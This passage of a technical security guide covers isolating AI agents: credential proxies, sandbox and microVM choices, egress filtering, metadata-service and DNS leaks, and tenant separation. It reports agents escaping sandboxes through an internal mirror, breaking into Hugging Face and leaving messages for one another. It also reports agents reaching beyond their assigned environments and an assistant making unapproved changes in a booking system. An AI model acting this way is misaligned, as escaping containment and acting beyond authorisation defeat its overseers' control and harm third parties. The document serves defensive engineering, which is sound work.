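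Any proxy also concentrates credentials, as LiteLLM does with provider keys, so an attacker who takes it over gains more than they would from any single agent. A proxy is still usually worthwhile, because an operator can more easily keep one small server well patched than twenty agents that read text from strangers. However, it needs the same protection as the platform's control interface.

A credential proxy can't stop an agent from misusing an action it is allowed to take. An attacker who controls Maya's agent can have it push a harmful change to a working branch, and the proxy will add the key because the request is permitted. The token is genuine and the log contains the right names. The attacker can also run up a bill through a model key that they never see. Benkovich and Valkov list firm spending limits among the features Agyn still lacks. The proxy does ensure that the attacker loses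 access when the operator stops the agent, since the attacker has no copy of the key.

Limiting misuse requires checking what the agent asks for. Kubernetes' role system can allow an agent to scale a service but cannot stop it from scaling the service to zero copies. Podala Narasimha adds a policy that blocks this inside the cluster's API server, where it applies even if an attacker steals the agent's token and bypasses the gateway. But the policy only requires at least one copy, so a manipulated agent could still cut a busy checkout service to a single copy.

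## Isolating the code that agents run from the host

Credential proxies and checks on tool arguments control what an agent asks other services to do. Many agents also run code, such as a test suite or a script they have just written, and that code can act directly on the host, the machine it runs on. A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change and contact. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host.

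To open a file, a program must make a system call, a request to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system and controls files, memory and devices. The strength of a sandbox depends largely on which kernel receives these calls and what that kernel can access.

### One file read at six levels of isolation

Suppose Maya's agent runs a test that an attacker has tampered with, and the test tries to open the file containing Paperclip's master key.

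Paperclip's process adapter runs the test as a child process under the server's own account, so the kernel lets the test read the key. The test shares the server's files, network and privileges, so an attacker doesn't need to exploit a flaw. Add-ons for agent programs can have the same access. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that extensions for Pi, an open-source agent program, run with the user's system permissions.

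If the operator runs agents under a separate account, the kernel checks the key file's permissions and blocks that account from reading it. The code that agents run still shares the host's kernel and network, and it can read any file open to all accounts. A careless file permission or a kernel flaw that gives ordinary accounts administrator rights can break this boundary.

Linux can restrict a process without a container. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that combines Landlock, which limits a process to listed files and ports, with seccomp, which blocks chosen system calls. The tool needs no administrator rights and by default denies access to the rest of the developer's home folder. It does not protect against flaws in the kernel.

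A container is a group of processes with its own view of the machine's files, processes and network. Inside one, the path to the master key leads into the container's own file tree, where no such file exists. But all containers on the machine share the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel or in the program that starts containers can break the boundary. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) describes an example of each. Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847) was a kernel flaw that let ordinary users change files they were only allowed to read. Leaky Vessels (CVE-2024-21626) was a flaw in runc, the program that starts Docker's containers, and could place a new container's working folder in the host's file system. Operators can also break the boundary by accident if they share the key's folder or Docker's control socket with the container.

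A hardened container still shares the host's kernel but has fewer rights and can make fewer system calls. The key file is still absent from the container. Hardening helps when something else goes wrong. For example, if the operator mistakenly shares the key's folder with the container, the kernel can still refuse access to a process that runs under an unprivileged account.

Hardening cannot block ordinary file reads, because every program needs them, so agents can still trigger kernel bugs in file handling. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at the AI company DeepSeek in which an agent searched every file from the root directory down. The agent was not attacking anything, but one of the kernel's own special files triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, so such a crash does not spread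 to the physical server's kernel.

gVisor places a substitute kernel, called the Sentry, between the container and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary program that handles the container's system calls itself. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface* describes a second component, the Gofer, which passes the container's file requests to the host. When the test asks for the master key, the Sentry looks in the container's file tree and finds nothing. The host's kernel is still underneath, but it receives only the calls that gVisor's own programs make. An attacker would usually need one flaw in the Sentry and another in the host's kernel, although a single mistake in how gVisor resolves file paths could expose a host file. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates this isolation as weaker than full virtualization because gVisor still relies on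 the host's operating system.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, built to start quickly. Firecracker runs microVMs, and Kata Containers puts each Kubernetes pod in a lightweight virtual machine. The test's call goes to the guest kernel inside the virtual machine, which searches a virtual disk that does not contain the key. To reach the host, an attacker who controls the guest kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, or in one of its virtual devices. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (Anjali and Swift, 2025) lists the kernel as shared for ordinary containers and gVisor and as isolated for Firecracker. The hardware is shared in every case, so attacks that infer data from a processor's timing remain possible.

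### What stronger isolation costs

Moore and Zenla compared four systems on one eight-core machine. They work for Edera, which develops a competing isolation product. Their start-up times include every step until the container is running, except downloading the image.

| System | Start-up | Processor test, events per second |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | 0.57 s | 368 |
| gVisor | 0.68 s | 367 |
| Kata Containers | 1.9 s | 367 |
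| Firecracker | 2.4 s | 184 |

Pure computation makes few system calls, so isolation hardly slows it. Moore and Zenla attribute Firecracker's low score to poor use of its four virtual processors, which they could not configure more finely, so the score is weak evidence about microVMs in general. Firecracker can boot a virtual machine much faster than the table suggests. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) gives a boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, but that excludes starting a container inside the virtual machine.

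Isolation slows programs more when they make many system calls. In Moore and Zenla's tests, building the Linux kernel took at least 1.5 times as long under gVisor or Kata as under Docker. A web server test took 220 milliseconds under gVisor and 15 under Docker.

This slowdown affects agents less because they spend much of their time waiting for a model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor slowed sequential file reads by roughly 20% to 40% and added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. *ParaCell* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running tools takes about 40% of an agent's completion time. If so, a sandbox that slows tools by 20% lengthens the whole task by about 8%.

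Virtual machines can even be faster than containers at simple system calls. Wu and colleagues measured 96 nanoseconds for one call in a Kata-style virtual machine and 404 in an ordinary container, with protections against processor side-channel attacks turned on. Those protections slow every call from a container to the host's kernel, while a call in the virtual machine goes only to the guest kernel.

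Memory use is a larger drawback. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) measured about 50 MB for an idle agent container and 200 MB at its peak. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server. These counts are not hard limits, but they suggest that a microVM takes up roughly four times as much of a server as a container. Part of the difference arises because the host and each guest keep their own copies of the same files in memory. When DeepSeek let microVMs share one copy, peak memory use fell by 40.2%. Virtual machines also tend to receive memory in large blocks. Wu and colleagues' agent runs used an average of 23.3% more memory with 2 MB blocks than with 4 KB blocks.

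Many cloud servers are virtual machines, and a microVM inside one runs less efficiently. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which this nesting increased container start-up time by 114%. Some cloud servers do not support nesting at all. gVisor can run on those servers because it does not require hardware virtualization. However, it does not implement every Linux system call, so some programs fail under it.

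Restricting individual processes adds the least overhead. Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to a command's start, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run a trivial command. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules on agents' actions from within the operating system. With 32 rules, it slowed a replay of agent actions by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. These tests measured only actions that broke no rule.

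Compatibility matters as much as speed, since developers may turn off a sandbox that breaks their tools. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on 23 capability tests. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19, and the other three each passed 12.

### A hardened sandbox, line by line

Podala Narasimha's paper includes a definition of a hardened sandbox for Kubernetes. It combines gVisor with restrictions on the container inside:

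| Setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| gVisor as the runtime | Code calling the host's kernel directly |
| No service-account token | Code using the pod's identity to call the cluster's API |
| Non-root user | Code starting with an administrator's rights inside the container |
| Default seccomp filter | System calls that ordinary programs rarely need |
| No privilege escalation | A program gaining more rights than the process that started it, for example through sudo |
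| Read-only root file system | Code replacing system programs that later commands will run |
| All capabilities dropped | Use of separate administrator powers, such as mounting disks or changing network settings |
| Image pinned by digest | Someone swapping the image behind a familiar name |
| One processor, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary storage | A runaway program starving its neighbors |

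Some lines overlap on purpose. A process that doesn't run as root normally has few capabilities, but dropping them all also guards against an image that grants some to its programs. The root file system is read-only, so the definition adds a small writable folder for the agent's work. An agent that needs to install packages has to put them there, or the operator has to include them in the image.

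A digest identifies an image's exact contents. Pinning an image to its digest stops automatic updates, so someone has to change the digest when a patched image comes out.

The definition doesn't limit running time or the number of processes. Kubernetes sets the process limit in each machine's configuration, which operators should check. Without a time limit, a cryptocurrency miner that stays within its one processor could run until someone notices. Ghosh's Tracekit Box, which runs each agent job in its own Firecracker microVM, stops a job after an hour by default. Operators also need to limit the output that the platform saves outside the sandbox. At DeepSeek, an agent ran a command that prints text endlessly, and the platform recorded tens of gigabytes of the output.

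If the line that selects gVisor is missing, Kubernetes reports no error and uses the cluster's default runtime, which usually runs ordinary containers. The cluster should therefore reject any sandbox that does not specify an approved runtime.

Podala Narasimha reports no measured results for the definition or the rest of the design. Operators can at least test its individual lines by starting a sandbox and trying to write to a system folder or read a token. Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock this way with ten checks, and all ten gave the expected result. Such tests find configuration mistakes, but not unknown flaws in the runtime.

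In 2026, DeepSeek (according to Huang and colleagues) and OpenAI (according to Ghosh) disclosed that agents had tried to access resources outside their assigned environments. Operators should therefore deny agents access to anything their task does not need and test each limit from inside the sandbox, rather than rely on agents to stay within their task.

No sandbox setting controls what an agent does through a service it is allowed to use. Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), describes an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system and removed another customer from a waiting list. Isolating the assistant from its host would not have prevented this, because it made the changes in the gym's system.

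### Agent Sandbox and pre-warmed pools

Kubernetes normally manages groups of interchangeable pods, but an agent's session needs one particular pod that keeps its files and that the platform can find again. Agent Sandbox, an open-source project within Kubernetes, adds an object type called Sandbox for this purpose and a controller that creates and manages the pods. It relies on the runtime that the operator selects, such as gVisor or Kata, to isolate the code and does not provide isolation itself.

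Giving every session a new sandbox is practical only if sandboxes start quickly, so Agent Sandbox supports pre-warmed pools. The operator writes a template, and the controller starts several sandboxes from it before anyone needs them. When a session begins, the platform submits a claim and receives a waiting sandbox, and the controller starts a replacement. Podala Narasimha reports that Google's managed version, which uses gVisor, provides a sandbox in under a second.

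Sandboxes take up capacity even while they wait to be used. Podala Narasimha's definition sets limits but no separate reservations, so Kubernetes reserves the full limit for each pod. An idle pool of 20 would reserve 20 processors and 20 GiB of memory. Operators can specify smaller reservations, but the machine may then run short of processor time or memory when many sessions are busy at once.

A pre-warmed sandbox should contain only what every session may have. The platform should add the task's files, and any credentials that must be inside, after a session claims the sandbox. The same applies to snapshots, which save a running program's memory so that later copies can skip the start-up work. *Readie* (2026) starts each script from a snapshot that already contains most of the software packages it needs, which shortened start-up in tests on 15,000 scripts. Each script gets its own isolated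 container, but every copy begins with the same memory, so a secret loaded before the snapshot would be in all of them. *Readie* also warns that some other techniques let separate requests share live memory, which can weaken isolation.

The platform should delete the sandbox after the session instead of returning it to the pool, especially if the next user might be another tenant. *AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba Cloud gives each session its own virtual machine and destroys it when the session ends.

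The large cloud providers differ in how much of this they manage. According to Podala Narasimha, Google offers gVisor and Agent Sandbox as managed features of its Kubernetes service. Microsoft's service offers Kata. Amazon's has no managed sandbox runtime, so operators must install gVisor or Kata themselves and keep it patched.

### What has to stay outside the sandbox

A sandbox protects only what is outside it. If an operator put all of Paperclip in a container but kept using the process adapter, the tampered test would run in the same container as the server. The container would protect the host's other files, but the test could still read the master key.

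The control server, its database and its secrets belong outside the sandbox. Code that can write to the database could define a new agent that runs without a sandbox. Approval records and logs should also be outside, or an attacker could approve their own request and delete the evidence.

The sandbox still has to communicate with the platform, and a single narrow connection is easier to defend than a shared network. DeepSeek keeps its training servers and sandboxes on isolated networks that are allowed to communicate only through an API server. Sandboxes should also be unable to create other sandboxes, since code inside one could request a copy with weaker settings. In Podala Narasimha's design, a separate tool server makes these requests and the sandboxes have no rights in the cluster.

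The program that reads from a sandbox can be attacked through what it reads. Tracekit Box's host program treats every message from the microVM as hostile. It limits message size, parses messages strictly and checks any file paths they contain. Ghosh tested the project's parsers and secret-handling code with large numbers of malformed inputs and found nine problems, all since fixed. The current version does not use Firecracker's jailer, a companion program that confines Firecracker on the host, so an attacker who broke out through a flaw in Firecracker would face one less barrier.

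Running the whole agent inside a sandbox is safer than running only its tools there, provided that a credential proxy outside the sandbox supplies the model key. Shuru, one of the products in the *SideKernel* comparison, lets an agent on the host run its tools in a sandbox. This keeps the model key out of the sandbox, but planted text can control the agent program too, and any tool it runs directly on the host bypasses the isolation. Tracekit Box runs the whole agent in a microVM and uses a credential proxy outside it. It also leaves credential files out when it copies a repository into the microVM.

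### Files that leave the sandbox

The agent's finished work has to leave the sandbox, and a harmful file in it can take effect afterward. Suppose Maya's agent repairs a repository but also adds a task to the editor's settings. Her editor could then run that task on her laptop, outside any sandbox. If the agent also changed a build workflow, the company's build server could run it at the next push, with that server's credentials.

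Tracekit Box handles this risk in several steps:

1. When the job stops, the microVM produces a patch, a list of the changes the agent made. The host treats the patch as untrusted.
2. The host parses the patch strictly and checks that Git, the version-control program, interprets it in the same way. Otherwise, a reviewer could approve one change and Git could apply another.
3. The host builds the changed files in a temporary folder, with the user's own Git settings turned off so that the patch cannot trigger programs they specify.
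4. A separate program, the signer, approves or refuses each file and records the decision. Sensitive files also need the operator's explicit consent.
5. The host confirms that nobody has changed the real files in the meantime, then writes the approved versions. It does not write through folders that are links to other locations.

The sensitive files include build workflows, Git settings, editor tasks, development-container settings and credential files. Like OpenClaw's list of protected settings, this list can have gaps. For example, it omits Makefiles, which contain commands that run when a developer builds the project.

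Even a complete list would not make the remaining files safe, because ordinary source files can also contain harmful commands. The agent could put one in the test it was supposed to repair, and it would run when Maya starts the test. Someone should review the changes, and tests of unreviewed changes should also run in a sandbox.

The same caution applies to other programs that open an agent's output, such as a document converter or a log viewer, and to the platform itself when it extracts session state for the next run. These programs should check the format and size of what they read, refuse links that lead outside the expected folder, and never execute any of it. Complex formats are safest to process in another sandbox.

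### Choosing a level

The choice of isolation depends on who wrote the code and whose data is on the same host, because an attacker who escapes could reach every file, credential and running program there. Code that an agent writes should count as the work of whoever supplied the least trusted text the agent has read. For example, if an agent has read a public web page, its scripts should count as a stranger's.

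The table gives a reasonable minimum for each combination:

| Who wrote the code | Only replaceable data nearby | The operator's secrets or private data nearby | Other tenants' data nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted people, with review | Separate account | Container | Hardened container |
| An agent that has read only trusted text | Container | Hardened container | MicroVM |
| A stranger, or an agent that has read outside text | Hardened container | gVisor or microVM | MicroVM |

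The table omits running agents as child processes of the server because the server's secrets are always nearby. Wang and Zheng likewise recommend microVMs where hostile tenants share a machine, even though their tool starts much faster. DeepSeek uses containers for most software engineering tasks and microVMs for security-sensitive ones.

The choice between gVisor and a microVM usually depends on the workload. gVisor suits cloud servers without hardware virtualization and agents that mostly wait for a model to respond. A microVM suits large builds that need full Linux compatibility, if the server has enough memory.

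Operators can also move agents to a separate machine that holds no secrets and no other tenant's files, which reduces what an escape can expose. A small team may find this easier than installing a new runtime on its existing server.

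## Restricting what agents can reach over the network

If the operator moves Maya's agent into a microVM, the test an attacker tampered with can no longer reach Paperclip's master key. It can still read Maya's repository, because the agent needs those files. If the microVM has open network access, the test can send them to the attacker's server without needing to escape.

The test can also search the company's network for other machines, including internal services that require no credentials. Tuttle (2026), writing for the hosting company Vercel in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, adds that the code could attack systems elsewhere on the internet. Limiting egress, the traffic that leaves an agent or its sandbox, prevents much of this. It also removes one of the three conditions that a prompt injection usually needs to do serious harm.

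### One request on its way out

Suppose Maya's test suite needs a package from packages.example.com. It first looks up the domain's network address through a DNS resolver, where a filter can block any name that isn't on an approved list. But a program can skip the lookup by using a hard-coded address, as the developer who posts as cramforce points out.

The program then opens a connection to the address. A firewall can block the connection by address or port, whatever protocol the program uses. Because one address may host many sites, the firewall cannot identify which site the program is connecting to.

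Next, the program sets up TLS encryption. The program's first message normally contains the site's name in plain text, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). A filter can check this name against its list and pass the connection on without decrypting it. This also works for encrypted database connections but not for plain HTTP, which has no such message.

An SNI filter checks the host name sent when a TLS connection opens, but it cannot read the Host header in the encrypted request that follows. Vercel warns in *Sandbox firewall* that the two names can differ. Many hosting providers reject requests where they do, but others may serve a different site from the one the operator allowed. Vercel recommends allowing specific host names whose servers host nothing else, or having a proxy set the Host header.

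An inspecting proxy decrypts each request, reads all of it and forwards it to the site over a second connection. It can allow downloads from one folder and refuse uploads, and it can also act as a credential proxy. The sandbox has to trust certificates that the proxy issues, and programs with their own list of trusted certificates need extra configuration. Vercel and Cloudflare (2026) create a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, so one sandbox's signing key can't be used against the others.

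The filter has to run outside the sandbox, where the agent's code cannot turn it off. Vercel's filter runs on the host and redirects all outgoing TCP connections and name lookups through itself. Many other sandboxes specify the proxy in an environment variable, which hostile code can ignore. This is safe only if a firewall blocks every connection that bypasses the proxy.

### Building the policy from nothing

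Kubernetes lets pods connect anywhere by default, and Vercel's sandboxes also start with open internet access. Podala Narasimha instead starts with no access and adds what the agent needs:

1. Deny all traffic in and out. The agent cannot even look up a name, and other programs cannot connect to any port it opens.
2. Allow name lookups, but only through the cluster's own DNS service.
3. Allow the gateway, on a single port. The agent reaches its tools through it.
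4. Allow named hosts, each on the port for encrypted web traffic. The paper's example lists only the model provider's address. If an AI gateway handles model requests, the operator can allow that gateway instead and leave out the provider.

The resulting policy gives the agent no route to the cluster's API server, so it can change the cluster only through tool servers behind the gateway. Sandboxes for generated code typically get no external access.

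Small details can undo such a policy. Podala Narasimha's example allows lookups of any name in step 2, which leaves a way to send data out. The operator should limit lookups to the hosts in step 4 and the internal names the agent needs. Tuttle mentions software in which an empty allowlist leaves the network open. Vercel's firewall blocks everything when the list is empty, but a policy that allows only address ranges leaves name lookups unrestricted. If one of the ranges covers the whole internet, the domain rules have no effect. After each change, the operator should try to reach an unlisted site from inside the sandbox, by name and by address.

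### Why addresses are a poor substitute for names

Kubernetes' standard network policies identify outside destinations by IP address. A model provider can change its addresses at any time, so a list that is correct today may block the provider next week, or allow an address that now belongs to someone else. Allowing the whole address range of the cloud that hosts the provider prevents these outages but also lets the agent reach other customers of that cloud, possibly including an attacker who has rented a server there.

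Rules based on domain names keep the list of allowed addresses current. Cilium, an open-source network plugin for Kubernetes, watches DNS responses and allows the addresses returned for listed names. Because it still filters by address, other sites at the same address stay reachable unless something also checks the SNI field, which carries the requested server name.

Podala Narasimha compares what the large cloud providers offer. Google's rules for filtering by domain name cover at most 50 addresses per name. Microsoft's are a paid add-on that may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod. The paper reports that Amazon's own network plugin has no such rules, so operators need Cilium or a proxy that all traffic must use. These features change often, so operators should check Amazon's current documentation before installing a substitute. All three providers also offer private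 connections to their model services, so operators can allow one private address instead of a public one.

IP address rules are still useful for private networks and unencrypted protocols. They also protect against an allowed domain name that someone has pointed at an internal machine. Vercel's firewall checks both the name and the address, and it blocks connections to a denied address range even if the name is allowed.

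### The metadata service

On the large clouds, a machine gets its cloud credentials from a metadata service, usually at 169.254.169.254. The service requires no password because only programs on the machine should be able to reach it, but containers on the machine often can too.

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a web application to send a request to an address of the attacker's choice. NVD's *CVE-2026-44578* entry describes such a flaw in Next.js, a web framework, that may expose cloud metadata services. In many of these attacks, the attacker controls the address but not the headers, so cloud providers have added a safeguard that can block the requests by requiring a special header. The newer version of Amazon's metadata service requires a session token, which the caller must obtain with a different type of request and then send in a header.

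A program inside a sandbox can request both the session token and the credentials itself, so requiring a token does not stop it. Hadad (2026), in *Cracks in the Bedrock*, examined Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a managed service for running agents, and found that its metadata service gave out credentials without a session token. This was a serious risk for the component that hosts an agent's own logic, because a forged request could have exposed the agent's credentials. Hadad did not count it as a vulnerability in itself for the Code Interpreter, which is designed to run arbitrary code, because that code could get the credentials under either version of the metadata service. Amazon now starts newly deployed agents with only the newer version, which requires a token, but the Code Interpreter has both versions available by default.

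The operator therefore has to block the address with a network rule outside the sandbox. A policy that denies all traffic by default does this, unless it also allows a broad address range that includes the address. A proxy that fetches pages for the sandbox needs the same rule, or code in the sandbox could use the proxy to fetch the credentials.

Agents with their own cloud role need more care. On Google's Kubernetes service, pods receive their workload identity credentials through the same address, so blocking it would cut off those credentials. Sandboxes for generated code rarely need a cloud role, and the operator can block the address for them completely. If a provider runs the sandbox and offers no way to block the address, the attached role should have almost no rights. Unit 42, the research team that published Hadad's work, notes that customers often give powerful roles to interpreters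 they believe are isolated.

### Leaks through permitted destinations

Name lookups can leak data even when the firewall blocks every other connection. A resolver that does not have an address stored forwards the query, eventually to a server that the domain's owner controls. The requested name can carry data to that owner, and the answer can carry instructions back.

Hadad found this weakness in AgentCore's "sandbox" mode, which Amazon had described as "complete isolation with no external access." The mode blocked direct connections to outside sites but resolved any public domain name. Amazon has since changed its documentation to say the mode allows name lookups and access to S3, its storage service. For full isolation, Amazon recommends connecting the interpreter to the customer's own virtual network, where a DNS firewall can block unwanted lookups. A sandbox that sends all its outside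 traffic through a proxy doesn't need to make outside lookups itself, because the proxy can make them.

Permitted sites that accept uploads are harder to deal with. If the allowlist includes a public code host, an attacker can open an account there and put that account's key in the planted text, and the agent can then upload Maya's files to it. A filter that checks only names cannot distinguish this from a legitimate upload to the company's own repository. Storage services and package registries have the same problem. Podala Narasimha also counts the model provider as a remaining leak, since anything in the agent's context is sent to the provider by design.

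An inspecting proxy can replace the credential in each request with the operator's own, so the attacker's key never reaches the site. It can also restrict paths and methods. In Vercel's firewall, requests that match no rule go to the site unchanged, so the operator has to add a final rule that rejects them. Refusing uploads does not stop every leak, because the web address in a download request can also contain data.

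Filters can have flaws. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reports that researchers disclosed a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's filter in October that could let agents send data outside approved networks. Vercel told the researchers it needed time to find a fix.

### Giving agents the access they need

Many programming tasks are impossible without installing packages or reading documentation. One compromise is to give the sandbox internet access while trusted commands install the packages, then block it before the agent's code runs. Packages can run their own code during installation, so the sandbox should hold no private data until access is blocked. The platform must also confirm that the policy blocking access applies to the running session. In Vercel's product, a policy update sometimes applies only to later sessions. The main drawback of this approach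 is that the agent cannot install a package it discovers it needs partway through a task.

An internal mirror, a server with copies of packages, lets the agent install them at any time. *Agent Sandboxing*, from the coding-agent company OpenHands, recommends stocking the mirror with only the necessary packages, imitating outside APIs locally, and allowing no outbound path, even through a proxy. It argues that if the mirror is compromised, the agent fails but does not escape, which is true only if the mirror itself cannot reach the internet.

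In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations exploited previously unknown flaws in an internal mirror, used it to reach the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The mirror also accepted files, and agents used it to leave messages for one another. The break-in began on 11 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. The agents' task was to find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their abilities. An ordinary coding agent is therefore less likely to attack its mirror unprompted, but one under an attacker's control might well do so.

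GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes that an agent that can take over an allowlisted service can reach whatever that service can. It recommends blocking a package mirror's administrative and token routes, since agents only need to download, and letting the mirror contact only the registries it copies from. Operators should also watch for unusual traffic, such as connections that stay open, and secure the mirror as if it were on the public internet. Read-only credentials would stop agents from leaving files on the mirror, provided the mirror enforces them. The safest mirror has no internet access and a separate job fills it with approved packages, so someone has to approve and add each new one.

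Agents that need documentation can fetch live pages through a read-only proxy that refuses uploads, but they can still send data out in the addresses they request. A stored copy of the pages avoids this if the server that holds it never contacts the original sites. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI now uses a stored version of the web when it trains its most advanced systems. According to its technical report, OpenAI allows some lower-risk research workloads to fetch live pages, case by case. Few operators could store much of the web, but most could store and regularly update the manuals for the software they use.

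For other destinations, the platform can hold the request until a person approves it. Podala Narasimha would send such traffic through an inspecting proxy and tie each approval to one specific action, with an expiry time. The request should show the full address, not just the host name, and whether the agent would read or upload data, since a familiar code host could be the destination for stolen files. Frequent approvals tire reviewers, so this works best when mirrors and stored pages already cover the common cases.

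None of these measures should depend on a single filter. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company used its strongest models to attack its containment, the models found new paths to the internet. OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network control for high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. Smaller operators can get a similar second layer from their cloud provider's firewall, which still applies if an attacker escapes to the host and turns off the filter there.

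## Keeping tenants and their agents apart

An agent in a well-isolated microVM with no internet access can still receive another tenant's data from the platform. Tenants' records are often in one database, their agents may search the same document index, and a single service account may fetch data for all of them.

### What tenants share

| Shared part | How data crosses over | Check that prevents it |
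|---|---|---|
| Database | A query omits the tenant filter | The database refuses to return other tenants' rows |
| Search index | The search returns the best match, whoever owns it | The server filters by tenant before the model receives any text |
| Agent memory | An agent retrieves a note from another tenant's session | Each tenant has its own store, or the server checks ownership on every read |
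| Message queue | A worker runs a job under the wrong tenant | The server sets the tenant on each job, and the worker gets credentials for that tenant only |
| Cache | Two tenants' requests produce the same lookup key | The key includes the tenant's identifier |
| Logs | One tenant's staff or agents can search everyone's prompts and errors | The server labels each entry and filters what each reader can search |
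| Secrets | Every agent in an account can read every secret | The platform ties each secret to particular agents |
| Service accounts | An agent's account has rights to other tenants' resources | Each agent's account has rights to named resources only |

All these checks need to take the tenant's identity from the verified sign-in. If they rely on a field that the caller or the agent fills in, anyone can name another tenant.

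Cache keys are easy to get wrong. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) warns that after a key collision, an agent may reuse another tenant's data and pass it on in later tool calls. Adding the tenant's name to the key does not always prevent collisions. If the platform joins clinic and user names with a hyphen, user "a-lee" at clinic "north" and user "lee" at clinic "north-a" both get the key "north-a-lee". Model servers also cache the processed beginnings of prompts, and *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) cites research in which prompts leaked between tenants through such a shared cache.

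An agent can leak one user's information to another even when no one is attacking it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that helps one scientist with crystallography experiments and saves the methods that worked in a shared knowledge base. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent may summarize those notes and reveal unpublished research.

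### Three designs

A provider can run all tenants on one shared system and label each record with its tenant, give each tenant its own database and workers, or run a separate installation for each tenant.

| Design | Cost | What one flaw can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Everything shared, with a tenant label on each record | Lowest, because a new tenant needs little more than a new label | Every tenant's records in a store, if one query lacks the filter |
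| Separate databases and workers behind one control interface | Higher, because idle databases and workers take up capacity | One tenant's data if the flaw is in a worker, but everyone's if it is in the control server |
| Separate installation or cloud account for each tenant | Highest, because the provider has to monitor and patch every copy | Usually one tenant's data, unless the flaw is in the provider's own administration system |

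In the first design, one missing check can expose every tenant, as when Paperclip's unguarded route for run data exposed every company on the installation. With separate installations, exploiting such a flaw exposes only one tenant at a time, but every installation has the flaw until the provider patches it, and an attacker who can reach them all can attack them one by one.

Tenants can often share model servers even when their data is separate. Arceo and Narsing (2026) point out in *Securing the Agent* that giving each tenant its own model servers multiplies the cost by the number of tenants. A provider with 50 tenants and four models would need 200 model endpoints instead of four.

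The shared design is safer if the cloud enforces the labels. AWS's *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants* describes an example in which many clinics use the same agents. Each user's sign-in token is signed and contains the clinic's identifier. The platform obtains temporary credentials for that clinic, and the database does not return another clinic's rows even if a query doesn't filter by clinic. Each session runs in its own microVM.

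AWS's sample code keeps tenants (here, clinics) apart if a developer forgets a filter, but probably not if an attacker runs code inside the agent's process. To read memory, that process requests temporary credentials and states which clinic they are for, and the access policy checks only that it has named one. For tool calls, the gateway verifies the user's token but takes the clinic from a separate header that the agent sends, and AWS describes no step that compares the two. The code therefore only partly supports AWS's conclusion that separating tenants does not require complex logic in the application. A service outside the agent's process should read the clinic from the signed token and issue the credentials.

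For most providers, a reasonable compromise is to share the control interface and model servers but give each tenant its own database and workers. Separate installations make sense for tenants whose data would cause serious harm if it leaked, as long as the provider can patch them all quickly.

### Filtering documents before the model receives them

A search index ranks documents by how well they match a query, regardless of who owns them. If someone in finance asks about the engineering roadmap, the best match is an engineering document. Arceo and Narsing therefore add a second condition. For a query q from user u, the search may return only these documents d from the collection D:

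{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here θ is the minimum relevance, and P is the access policy.

To apply the policy, the server labels each document with its tenant when storing it. When a user searches, the server checks whether that user may search the index at all, then drops every passage the user isn't allowed to read. Only the remaining passages go into the prompt. The server has to filter passages before they enter the prompt because a model may reveal anything in its prompt, even if its instructions forbid it.

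In many agent programs, the client runs the agent's loop of model and tool calls. If the client also adds the tenant filter, a user can modify the client to leave the filter out or to call an unfiltered search directly. Arceo and Narsing tested OGX, open-source software in which the server can run the loop instead. The server stores the conversation, authorizes each tool call and performs the search, so the client still chooses the question but has no control over the filter.

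A server that filters every search by the caller's verified tenant protects the documents wherever the agent loop runs. Running the loop on the server extends this protection to conversation history and tools, except those designed to run on the client.

Arceo and Narsing created three fictional tenants with 100 documents each and ran 300 queries that asked for another tenant's documents. Without the filter, 98% to 100% of the queries returned at least one passage that the user should not have received. With the filter, none did. They also tried 90 prompt injections, all of which failed with the filter on. Without it, 80% retrieved another tenant's data when the client ran the loop and 62% when the server did, so moving the loop to the server gives little protection by itself.

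The high leak rates come from queries designed to cross the boundary, so they do not measure how often ordinary questions would cause leaks. The zero leak rates depend on correct labels and on linking each user to the right tenant, and the test used a simulated sign-in service. If someone uploads a document under the wrong tenant, the filter will let the wrong people read it. The filter also cannot remove what a model has learned, so a provider should not train a shared model on one tenant's documents.

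The filter added about 19 milliseconds to a search, mostly from contacting the sign-in service. Running the loop on the server added about three seconds to a response and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle at high load.

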